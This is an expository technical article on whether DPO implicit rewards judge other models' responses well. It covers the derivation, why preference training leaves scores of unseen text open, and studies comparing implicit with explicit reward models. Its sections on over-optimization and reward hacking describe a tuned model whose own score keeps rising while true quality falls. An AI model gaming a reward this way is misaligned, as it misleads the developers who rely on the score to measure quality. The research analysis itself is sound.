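# Implicit rewards from preference-tuned models as judges of other models' outputs

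## What an implicit reward is and how its validity can be tested

An implicit reward is a score for a piece of text, computed from the probabilities that two language models give it. One of them, the tuned model, was trained on human or automated preferences. The other, the reference model, is usually the same model before that training. The more the tuning raised the text's probability, the higher the score. *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the score together with a training method, DPO.

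Developers use judges that take little compute to rank answers, filter training data, pick the best of several drafts or train a smaller model. In most of these uses, a model other than the judge wrote the text. Experiments are needed to check whether the score still tracks quality in those cases, because the mathematics behind it guarantees less than it seems to.

### From preferences to a score

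A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its text. For a prompt x, the probability of a response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

These products are tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A log-probability of −30 is a probability of about one in ten trillion.

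Preference data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the better one. To get from labels to numbers, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that only the difference between two rewards affects the choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

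Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%.

The older way of using such data, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first fit an explicit reward model, a language model with an added output layer that returns one number for a response. They then train the language model π to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over responses that π itself generates. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference model π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. Without that price, the model could drift into text on which the reward model is unreliable.

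This objective has an exact solution. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over π's own responses, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the average of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β

Now define a new distribution, the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, π* is the optimum.

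DPO rests on reading that result backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so Z(x) stays unknown. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β · log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. DPO therefore skips the separate reward model and adjusts π directly until differences in β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), called the implicit reward, predict the labels.

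### A worked example

Take two responses to one prompt and β = 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues.

| Response | Log-probability, tuned model | Log-probability, reference model | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −42 | −45 | 3 | 0.30 |
| B | −30 | −30.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The tuned model is about 160,000 times more likely to write B than A. Yet A scores higher because tuning multiplied A's probability by 20 and B's by only 1.6. The reward gap of 0.25 corresponds to a predicted probability of about 56% that A is preferred. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the comparison measures how tuning changed the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so A can score higher even if both responses have become less probable.

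The choice of β changes the size of the scores but never their order. With β = 0.5, the same log-probabilities would give A a 78% preference. The choice of reference model, however, can change the order. In *RewardBench*, a public test of reward models, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy fell to about the level of guessing when they scored with a similar but wrong reference model. When they dropped the reference and compared raw probabilities, 14 models lost between 4.5 and 18 points, though three Qwen chat models gained 25 to 36 points on the easier chat pairs. Those gains may be partly because Qwen's developers had not clearly documented which reference model they used.

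The β · log Z(x) term does not cancel when we compare responses to different prompts. Suppose every response to one prompt is equally excellent and every response to another is equally bad. Neither prompt gives any basis for preferring one response over another, so the optimal model equals the reference model and all the implicit rewards are zero. The true difference in quality is entirely in β · log Z(x), which the score leaves out. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) add in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that the DPO loss gives training no incentive to preserve a good estimate of that term. We therefore cannot tell which response is better from a score of 0.30 on one prompt and 0.05 on another.

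### What the derivation guarantees

The formula can score any text, whoever wrote it. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some positive probability, so the ratio exists for another model's answer or even a string of random characters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) includes a proof that every model is the KL-regularized optimum of its own implicit reward, so the fit between the two is not evidence of quality. If someone trains a model to ramble, for example, rambling is optimal under its implicit reward. Being able to compute a score therefore doesn't show that the score is meaningful.

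The derivation shows that the implicit reward is valid in one case, when the tuned model is exactly π* for the true reward on every response. Some of the conditions for this are mild. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) lists a finite Z(x) and two models that give positive probability to the same responses. Reaching the exact optimum is much harder.

One obstacle is the limited coverage of the training data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Importance of Online Data* that the claimed equivalence between DPO and the two-stage method assumes an implicit reward that is right for every prompt and response. Supervised training can at best make the average error small on responses like those in the data, and it leaves the scores of unseen responses largely undetermined. Their guarantee for DPO has the form C·√ε, where ε is the average squared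 error of the implicit reward on the reference model's responses, and C is the largest factor by which any model's probability for a response could exceed the reference model's. C is extremely large for real text. Response A above has a reference log-probability of −45, so a model that always wrote A would exceed the reference model's probability by a factor of e^45, or about 10^19. A bound this loose gives no assurance that the score works on such responses, though it does not show that the score fails.

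Limited model capacity is another problem. The derivation lets π be any distribution, but a real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then finds the nearest reward the model can express, with distance depending on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. Its example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with one parameter. Increasing the parameter makes the first response more probable and the second less so, and initially barely affects the third. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO increases the parameter to fit them. The first response then outscores the second, which has the highest true reward, and the model's average true reward falls below its starting value. This happens even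 with unlimited data and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The one-parameter example proves that such reversals are possible, but not that they are common.

The preferences may also not fit the Bradley-Terry model. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores can reproduce their choices. Wills and colleagues show that even consistent orderings can violate the model, because it requires the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A to sum to zero. They also show that a larger model does not remove this kind of error.

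### Ranking, selecting and training

The theory does not establish whether the score is valid, so researchers have to test it. Some tests are more likely than others to expose the score's errors.

The mildest test is ranking. The tester takes pairs of responses with known preferences and counts how often the preferred one scores higher. The standard measure is ranking accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines it with half credit for ties. The pairs exist before scoring begins, so the scorer doesn't influence which responses it scores. *RewardBench* has 2,985 prompts in its four main sections, and most of its text comes from models other than the one under test. Some chat pairs, for instance, compare a response from GPT-4 Turbo with one from the much weaker Alpaca 7B.

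A scorer's measured accuracy depends heavily on the pairs used to test it. Tulu 2 DPO 70B, a DPO model from the Allen Institute for AI, ranked 97.5% of the ordinary chat pairs correctly, 60.5% of the hard ones, and 52.8% of the pairs from older preference datasets. On *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark that covers more diverse preferences, the implicit reward of the later and smaller Tulu 3 8B DPO averaged 55.4, while an explicit reward model of the same size averaged 70.0.

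Selecting the best of many responses is a harder test for a scorer than ranking pairs. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses and the scorer keeps the one with the highest score. Rafailov and colleagues used this as a baseline for DPO, with an explicit reward model as the scorer, and found that on dialogue the gains levelled off at 128 samples. Taking the maximum favours responses that the scorer overrates. If one response in a hundred gets a wildly inflated score, a random pair contains such a response about 2% of the time, so ranking accuracy barely drops. A batch of 128 contains at least one 72% of the time, and best-of-N then selects an inflated response.

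A score is tested hardest when it is used as a training target. Another model, the student, learns to raise the score, either through reinforcement learning or by imitating a teacher's log-probabilities. Best-of-N can only choose among responses the generator already produces, whereas training can move the student towards text it would almost never have written before. If the score wrongly rewards such text, each update can make the error more frequent. Researchers call it over-optimization when the score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls.

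An implicit reward that ranks responses well will not necessarily pass the harder tests. Lambert and colleagues left open whether their benchmark predicts results in best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and, among models of the same size, found no discernible relationship between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the quality of the summaries. This evidence is indirect because each scoring model wrote the summaries itself, rather than a student model trained on its scores.

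### Two baselines for "unfamiliar" text

Whether a score gets worse on other models' responses depends on the baseline, which could be its performance on either the tuned model's own outputs or the data that model trained on. These two sets of responses are nearly the same in the textbook version of DPO, because developers sample both responses in each pair from the reference model, which is the model they then tune.

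In practice, developers often reuse existing datasets of responses written by other models. Rafailov and colleagues did this in the original DPO experiments. Their summarization pairs came from a different but similarly trained model, and their dialogue pairs came from a large model whose identity they did not know. To reduce the mismatch for dialogue, they first trained a reference model on the preferred responses. When a model is trained on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, the data may include none of its own responses. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that several language models supplied four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and GPT-4 scored them. The usual version of the dataset pairs the top response with one of the other three at random.

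Models are still tuned on both their own responses and other models' responses, partly because neither always produces the better model. *Tulu 3* (2024) found that mixing in the model's own responses worked better than using only other models' responses. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), Mistral-Base, a relatively weak model, improved more from pairs by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from its own, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it did worse with other models' data than with their own.

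The Mistral case shows how much the baselines can differ. Training on Qwen's pairs fitted the tuned Mistral's implicit reward to Qwen's prose. New answers from Qwen closely resemble that training data, even though another model wrote them. Mistral's own answers resemble it less, and a third model's answers may be unlike either Qwen's or Mistral's. The result of an experiment on response shift, a change in who or what wrote the responses while the prompts stay of the same kind, can therefore depend on which baseline is used.

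## Why preference training leaves the scores of unseen responses open

DPO's training labels carry no information about responses outside the training data, so the training objective alone does not determine how those responses are scored. Rafailov and colleagues proved a version of this claim in their 2024 study of over-optimization, then looked for its effects in models trained with DPO and two related methods. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) trains toward a fixed gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, and SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) stops widening the gap once it reaches a set margin.

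### Many policies fit the same comparisons

All three losses depend on the model only through the gap between the log-ratios, log(π/π_ref), of the two responses in each training pair. If both log-ratios fall by the same amount, the gap and the loss stay the same. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the probability removed from the pair goes to other responses, and the loss doesn't determine which ones.

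For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 under the reference model. One annotator preferred y₁ to y₂, another preferred y₂ to y₁, and nobody compared y₃ with either. The loss is therefore lowest when y₁ and y₂ have equal implicit rewards.

| Tuned model's probabilities (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Log-ratio of y₁ and of y₂ | Log-ratio of y₃ | y₃ minus y₁ |
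|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 | −2.08 | 1.50 | 3.58 |
| 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | 0.18 | −1.61 | −1.79 |

All three models reach the lowest possible DPO loss, 2·log 2, or about 1.39. Yet with β = 1, they give probabilities of 50%, 97% and 14% that people prefer y₃ to y₁. Two tuned models can therefore fit the same data equally well but rank an unseen answer in opposite ways.

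The general argument uses a matrix with one row per comparison and one column for every possible prompt and response. Each row has +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 elsewhere. The loss depends only on the product of this matrix and the list of log-ratios. Because the matrix has far more columns than rows, the log-ratios can change in many ways without changing the product. Rafailov and colleagues prove that infinitely many optimal models assign probability to unseen responses if some such change involves only responses in the data and every prompt has at least one response outside the data. The three-response example meets both conditions.

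Preference training can leave the scores of unseen responses open even when the labels are consistent. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse consistent data in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the reward gap within each pair grows, however large the gap becomes. To approach the minimum, a model only has to push the rejected responses' probabilities towards zero and leave the preferred ones with some positive probability, however small. It could therefore put almost all its probability on responses that are not in the training data. A larger β only slows the approach to this minimum.

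Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the problem likelihood underdetermination. They add that DPO's updates shrink towards zero once the gap between the two responses' scores is wide, so training does little to restore probability that both responses have lost.

### Where the probability goes

Rafailov and colleagues built a tree-shaped toy problem to test whether training actually finds such solutions. A small recurrent network starts at the root and chooses one of three actions at each step, much as a language model chooses tokens. The tree is small enough that they could track the probability of every path. They first trained the network to imitate three paths, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC using a single comparison between two of them.

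Unseen paths gained a substantial share of the probability, often concentrated on a few of them, at all three values of β tested (0.01, 0.1 and 0.5). Repeat DPO runs divided the probability differently, and in one run the preferred path kept much of its probability. We would expect this variation if the loss does not favor one outcome over another. But a single comparison is an extreme case of scarce data, so we can infer little about language models from the size of the effect.

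*Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses while training language models and found that it gradually declined, so other responses became more probable. This decline is not always harmful. Developers usually train the reference model on the preferred responses first, so these resemble samples from the reference model. The average log-ratio over such samples equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive and falls as the tuned model moves away from the reference model. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, output quality at first improved while the preferred responses' implicit rewards fell, and got worse only beyond a certain point. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) likewise concludes that the lost probability may go to good or bad responses, depending on the reference model and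 the dataset's size and composition.

### Quality rises, then falls

The main experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues trained each size with each of the three methods at seven values of β. Each training run made one pass through 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

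Win rates rose and then fell as the model's KL divergence from the reference model increased. Most runs with a low β, which lets the model move further from the reference, peaked after about 25% of the epoch and then declined. The 1B model drifted furthest and over-optimized almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimization, and at 6.9B it showed little or none. A formula from earlier work on explicit reward models, d·(a − b·log d) with d the square root of the KL divergence, fitted the win rates well. A simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the results are better evidence for the rise and fall than for that particular formula.

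Later work found the same pattern in newer models. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The models' win rates rose for the first few epochs, then dropped significantly. The team trained only small add-on modules, about 1% of the parameters, which may be why the decline came later than in the Pythia runs. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with DPO on the Reddit summaries, was losing to the model it started from by the second epoch.

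When the preference data do not determine a response's score, simple features such as length may influence it. Rafailov and colleagues had each model summarize held-out posts and regressed the log-ratio of each summary on its length. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1B model than in the larger ones, and more when a high β kept the model close to the reference. They hypothesize that a model extrapolates from simple features when its capacity is limited or it must stay close to the reference. But part of the relationship between length and score comes from summing the log-ratio over tokens. On a model's own text, the average token contributes a positive amount, so longer responses tend to score higher even if the model has learned no preference for length.

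Length is only part of the problem. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the training of the 2.8B model, over-optimization remained. Growing length is also not proof of underdetermination. Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B with KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad and does not rely on gaps within pairs. Average length still rose from 113.6 to 235.6, and the win rate fell by 6.64%.

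Neither the training loss nor ranking accuracy signaled the decline, and ranking accuracy did not track summary quality in these runs. Underdetermination is a possible explanation, because accuracy depends on the score gaps within pairs like those in the data, while the quality of a model's writing depends on how it spreads probability over all possible text.

### Reward hacking when the scorer is also the writer

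In reinforcement learning from human feedback, reward hacking occurs when the policy learns to generate new text that a separate reward model scores too highly. DPO doesn't search for such text, because it generates no text during training and scores only a fixed set of response pairs.

The tuned model's probabilities nevertheless affect both how it scores responses and how often it writes them. If tuning happens to multiply the probability of a poor unseen response by 20, the same change wrongly raises that response's score and exploits the error, because the model now writes the response 20 times as often.

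This also makes the score useless as a check on the model's own progress. By definition, the average log-ratio over a model's own responses is KL(π ‖ π_ref), so their average implicit reward is β times that divergence. It is never negative, and it grows as the model moves away from the reference, whether the text gets better or worse. Within a run, the hump-shaped curves therefore show the usual sign of reward hacking, with the score still rising while an outside judge's rating falls. For the same reason, a tuned model must score its own responses at least as high, on average, as its reference model's responses, so a higher average score for its own responses is not evidence that they are better.

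Rafailov and colleagues suggest another way errors on unseen text could spread. One can read the model's preference for a token as the token's own reward plus the value of what might follow. That value depends on every possible next token, including ones that never followed in the data. At low β it is close to the highest value among them, so a single overrated continuation could raise the value of every path that leads to it. This would fit the poor results at low β, though it is an interpretation, not something they measured.

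### What narrows the range of outcomes

The argument so far concerns the scores the loss permits, a much wider range than training produces. With enough data, this freedom disappears. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO loss has a single optimum when averaged over the whole sampling distribution instead of a finite set of pairs. However, that optimum settles the score of y₃ only if y₃ has some chance of appearing in a comparison. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a model can be optimal for DPO even if it agrees with the true optimum only on the responses in the data.

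The structure of the network matters more in practice. In the counterexamples, each response's probability can move almost independently, but a real network shares its parameters across all text, so training on one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones. Because the loss does not determine the scores of unseen responses, any accuracy on them must come from this sharing and from what the model learned before tuning. Experiments on unfamiliar responses are needed to measure how much accuracy remains.

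Sharing can also produce misleading scores. Fisch and colleagues analyse a model that uses only word counts. In this model, DPO moves probability from the preferred response towards text that repeats the word most overrepresented in that response relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer differs mainly by an extra "please", a string of nothing but "please" becomes more probable relative to that answer. The problem is worst when the two responses are nearly alike.

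Language models are far more complex, but they too have regularities unrelated to quality. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that probability can shift to outputs nobody preferred, particularly those that were already likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that this happened in Pythia-410M and that already improbable text lost a disproportionate amount of probability. A tuned model may assign low probability to another model's phrasing, so its score for a good answer could fall simply because the wording is unusual for it.

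Stopping early limits the drift, but developers need to know when to stop. Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs did not have the best win rate, and that better win rates often came with higher loss. Fisch and colleagues add that no stopping point suits every pair, because near-identical pairs can degrade while the model is still underfitting more distinct ones.

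A higher β also helps, up to a point. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tested models that produce structured audio settings. DPO models trained with a low β failed to keep the required output format on unfamiliar prompts, while models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses the model's own samples, kept it every time, even without a KL penalty. Very high values of β could also make the format harder to follow.

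### Repairs

One fix is to give unseen responses a default score. Guo and colleagues rewrite the DPO loss as the sum of a part that uses the labels and a part that does not. The label-free part penalizes differences between log-ratios, and standard DPO computes it only on the training pairs. When they extend it to all possible responses, every unseen or tied response ends up with the same ratio of model probability to reference probability. In the three-response example, y₁ and y₂ are tied and y₃ is unseen, so all three must have the same ratio. Because probabilities add up to 1, that ratio must be 1, and the only solution is the unchanged model (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

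Assigning a default score to unseen responses removes the arbitrary scores but adds no information, because an excellent unseen answer and gibberish would score the same. Summing over all possible text is also infeasible. The practical version, PRO, treats all unseen responses as one large response and fixes only their total probability, so it doesn't determine their individual scores. PRO did stabilize the model's output on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where it kept Pythia-6.9B's response length and win rate close to their initial levels. DPO made the responses much longer and lowered the win rate.

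Fisch and colleagues instead take the missing information from an explicit reward model, in a method called reward model distillation. They first train an explicit reward model r on the preference data, then tune the language model to minimize the average of

[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · (log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))]²

The target is now a finite difference in reward, so the gaps no longer grow without limit. The pairs also need no human labels, so developers can add any response that the reward model can score. In the three-response example, suppose r gives y₁ and y₂ the same reward and y₃ 0.6 less. With β = 1 and pairs that link all three responses, the only model that fits gives them probabilities of about (0.44, 0.44, 0.12).

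Fisch and colleagues prove that this recovers the optimum of the two-stage method if the pairs cover all prompts and responses and r is the true reward. Neither condition holds in practice. They reused the preference data for distillation, which still leaves the implicit reward unconstrained on text outside those pairs. The implicit reward can also inherit the explicit model's mistakes. To reduce this risk, they also trained a version with five reward models and a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

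The tests used summarization data in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, with a separate reward model in place of human judges. That model tended to score longer summaries higher, so data favouring short ones were the harder case. When longer summaries won half the time or less, all the distilled versions beat DPO and IPO, and the version with five reward models generally did best. On ordinary helpfulness data the benefit was small. The five-model version beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, against 64.2% for DPO. These tests evaluated text written by the tuned models, so they do not show that distillation makes the implicit reward a better judge of other models' text.

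Barla and colleagues avoid an explicit reward model by training several DPO models on separate parts of the data. In the theoretical version of their method, a response's score is the lowest that any of these models gives it, after the scores are put on a common scale. A response that one model overrates by accident therefore gains little unless the others also score it highly. Their guarantee requires the data to cover the responses of a good policy, whereas DPO requires coverage of the responses of every possible policy. However, they prove it only for models that store a separate probability for each response. In their experiments, win rates rose with ensemble size and levelled off at two or three members, depending on the model.

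### What learning theory guarantees

The statistical theory that Wills and colleagues published in October 2026 explains how DPO can succeed as a predictor of preferences without guaranteeing a better writer. Its central measure, contextual preference accuracy, is the expected ranking accuracy of the implicit reward on new pairs. They prove that

best possible accuracy − accuracy of the model ≤ √2 · √(excess loss)

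where the excess loss is how far the model's expected DPO loss lies above the lowest that any predictor could reach. An excess of 0.005, for example, guarantees accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best possible.

They then bound the excess loss by splitting it into three sources. The first is error from the model's limited capacity, which a larger network can reduce. The second is error from having finitely many pairs, which more data reduces but a larger network can increase. The third is error from preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, which they measure with triangle-curl. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they must then prefer A to C about 84% of the time. If the true figure is 70%, the log-odds around the triangle sum to 0.85 instead of zero. Triangle-curl is the average square of such sums. It adds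 at most 1/24 of its value to the bound, and it also sets a minimum for the excess loss if the preference probabilities and the model's predictions stay away from 0 and 1.

These guarantees are averages over the distribution that supplied the training pairs, and the theory assumes that both responses in each pair come from that distribution. In the three-response example, all three tuned models have the same contextual preference accuracy as long as new pairs contain only y₁ and y₂. If another model produces y₃, the bound no longer applies.

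## Implicit and explicit reward models compared on unfamiliar responses

The training data do not determine how a tuned model scores another model's responses, but its scores could still be accurate. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested this by training implicit and explicit reward models on the same preference data and comparing their ranking accuracy. The two were equally accurate on response pairs like those in training. The implicit reward was usually less accurate on unfamiliar pairs, by about 3 percentage points on average.

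### Training both scorers on the same data

Lin and colleagues started from three instruction-tuned models: Google's Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B, and a version of Mistral-7B. They trained each on one of three preference datasets. Anthropic's HH contains conversations with Claude that people labelled. Arena contains conversations in which users compared two chatbots. UltraFeedback is the largest of the three.

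Each scorer then ranked held-out pairs from its own training set and pairs from five other datasets. These were the other two training sets, a set of human-labelled summaries, and the Nectar and WebGPT datasets. Nectar has chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, and WebGPT has answers that people and models wrote using a web browser. The experiment used three random seeds for every combination, which produced 27 scorers of each kind.

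The team trained the explicit models for one pass through the data and the DPO models for two, at a lower learning rate and with β = 0.03. They chose both sets of settings for accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so they tuned neither kind of scorer on the unfamiliar sets.

The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of the comparisons on familiar data and over 90% of those on unfamiliar data. With Gemma-2B trained on HH, for example, both ranked 70.8% of held-out HH pairs correctly, but on the five unfamiliar sets the implicit reward averaged 59.7% and the explicit model 64.1%. Across all the unfamiliar settings, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 points on average and by 7 at most.

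Moving to unfamiliar pairs affected accuracy more than the choice of scorer did. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, both scorers got about 77% of familiar pairs right. On unfamiliar pairs, the implicit reward fell to 63.5% and the explicit model to 66.3%. Harder datasets could explain some of that drop, but not all of it, because accuracy on the same pairs also fell when the training set changed. On HH pairs, Gemma-2B's implicit reward scored 71% after training on HH, 57% after UltraFeedback and 52% after Arena. The explicit model scored almost the same, with 70%, 58% and 54%.

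All three training sets are older than Gemma, so no Gemma model wrote any of the responses in them. Gemma's implicit reward was therefore scoring other models' text even on the held-out pairs, where it matched the explicit model. It did worse than the explicit model when the text no longer resembled the training data.

### Where the implicit reward won

The 90% figure makes the explicit model's advantage look more uniform than it was. A win rate of 52% fits 14 wins in 27 runs, so Lin and colleagues probably counted each run once, using its average over the five unfamiliar sets. Results for single test sets are more mixed. For Gemma-2B, the implicit reward's accuracy minus the explicit model's was as follows, in percentage points:

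| Training set | UltraFeedback | HH | Arena | Nectar | WebGPT | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | +0.8 | −1.8 | (−1.3) | +1.0 | −0.4 | −3.5 |
| HH | −3.8 | (+0.3) | −4.7 | −5.0 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| UltraFeedback | (−3.5) | −1.2 | −3.2 | −4.3 | −4.9 | −1.8 |

The brackets mark familiar data. The implicit reward model narrowly beat the explicit one on 4 of the 15 tests on unfamiliar data, and lost several of the others by 4 or 5 points.

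Lin and colleagues note that Arena and Nectar are both chat datasets, which might explain why the implicit reward transferred well from one to the other. But similarity between datasets doesn't reliably predict such exceptions. UltraFeedback is even more similar to Nectar, since Nectar borrows some of its prompts and both use GPT-4's judgements, yet the implicit reward did 4.3 points worse than the explicit one on that pair. Small differences in the table also deserve little weight. The HH row implies averages of 60.6% and 63.0% on unfamiliar data, but the summary results give 59.7% and 64.1%, so the two sets of figures probably come from different runs.

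### Changing only the writer

Moving from one dataset to another changes the prompts, the writers and often the labellers at once. Lin and colleagues therefore tested response shift separately, using Gemma-2B scorers trained on UltraFeedback. Two versions of Llama-3-8B, Meta's instruction-tuned release and one that had gone through further rounds of DPO, wrote new answers to UltraFeedback's held-out prompts. GPT-4 then labelled the new pairs under UltraFeedback's original protocol.

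The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward model on both sets of Llama answers. The overall figures include this test, so the gap was at most 7 points.

The comparison between the two scorers is fair because both learned from the same data and ranked the same pairs. It is harder to tell how much accuracy either scorer lost because the answers came from an unfamiliar model. Each new set seems to pair two answers from the same Llama model, whereas UltraFeedback pairs answers from models of very different ability. Two answers from one model tend to be closer in quality, which makes them harder for any scorer to rank.

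The test compares the new writers with the writers in the training data. It includes no answers by Gemma-2B itself, so it cannot show whether Gemma-2B's implicit reward judges Gemma-2B's answers more accurately than Llama's.

The evidence is also limited to a single 2-billion-parameter scorer, one training set and one family of writers, with labels based on GPT-4's preferences. The choice of β may matter too. In the search over settings for Gemma-7B, β = 0.03 and β = 0.1 gave nearly the same accuracy on familiar pairs (80.5% and 80.4%). A higher β limited over-optimization in other experiments and might also have helped on unfamiliar responses, but the search could not detect this because it measured accuracy only on familiar pairs.

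A companion test changed the subject matter instead. The reward models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with labels from the same group of people. The implicit reward model again did worse than the explicit one, so its weakness is not specific to a change of writer. This may be because it depends more on the exact tokens in a response, an explanation that later experiments tested with paraphrases.

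### From ranking to choosing training data

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the weaker scorer led to a weaker model. They used iterative DPO, in which a model repeatedly learns from its own scored responses. After an initial round of DPO on UltraFeedback, Gemma-2B generated eight answers to each prompt in a new collection. A scorer rated them, and the highest- and lowest-rated answers became the next preference pair. One version used the explicit model as the scorer throughout, and the other used the implicit reward from the initial round.

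The team measured the results with AlpacaEval, where an automated judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. The win rates below are adjusted for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Scorer | Starting model | After initial DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

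The explicit reward model added 3.8 points to the initial DPO result, while the implicit one added only 1.0. A scorer that ranks responses slightly less accurately can therefore be much less useful. Keeping only the highest- and lowest-scored of eight answers increases the effect of scoring errors, as best-of-N sampling does.

This result is weaker evidence about judging other models' text than it might seem. In the first round, the same DPO model wrote the answers and supplied the implicit reward, yet the implicit reward still did worse, so unfamiliar writers cannot fully explain the gap. The new prompts may have contributed, and the model may also have had little to learn from preferences that its own probabilities already expressed. An explicit model's judgments are more independent of those probabilities. The experiment used one small model, and the published win rates have no error bars.

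### DPO models on *RewardBench*

The gap between released implicit and explicit scorers is much larger than 3 points on public benchmarks, which test scorers on text from a wide range of models. In the June 2024 results from Lambert and colleagues, the best explicit model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0 overall, while the best DPO model, the larger StableLM 2 12B Chat, scored 77.4. Among models with about 7 billion parameters, five leading explicit models scored from 79.3 to 89.0, and five DPO models scored from 66.4 to 73.4.

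The two kinds scored similarly on easy chat pairs. The gap was widest on pairs from older preference datasets, where those five DPO models scored between 47.7 and 53.5, about the same as guessing, and the explicit models scored between 71.7 and 75.3. Some explicit models had an unfair advantage because their developers had trained them on other parts of the same datasets. This can't explain the whole gap, because the Starling reward models had no such training and still scored 67.9 and 71.4.

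DPO models did better than explicit reward models on some of the hard chat pairs. In one group, where the rejected response is a fluent answer to a slightly different question, the DPO model Qwen1.5-14B-Chat ranked 83.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.9% for ArmoRM and 31.3% for Starling-RM-34B. Among DPO models, the overall score of Tulu 2 rose with size, from 71.7 at 7 billion parameters to 76.1 at 70 billion, but Qwen1.5 stayed between 68 and 70 from 7 to 72 billion.

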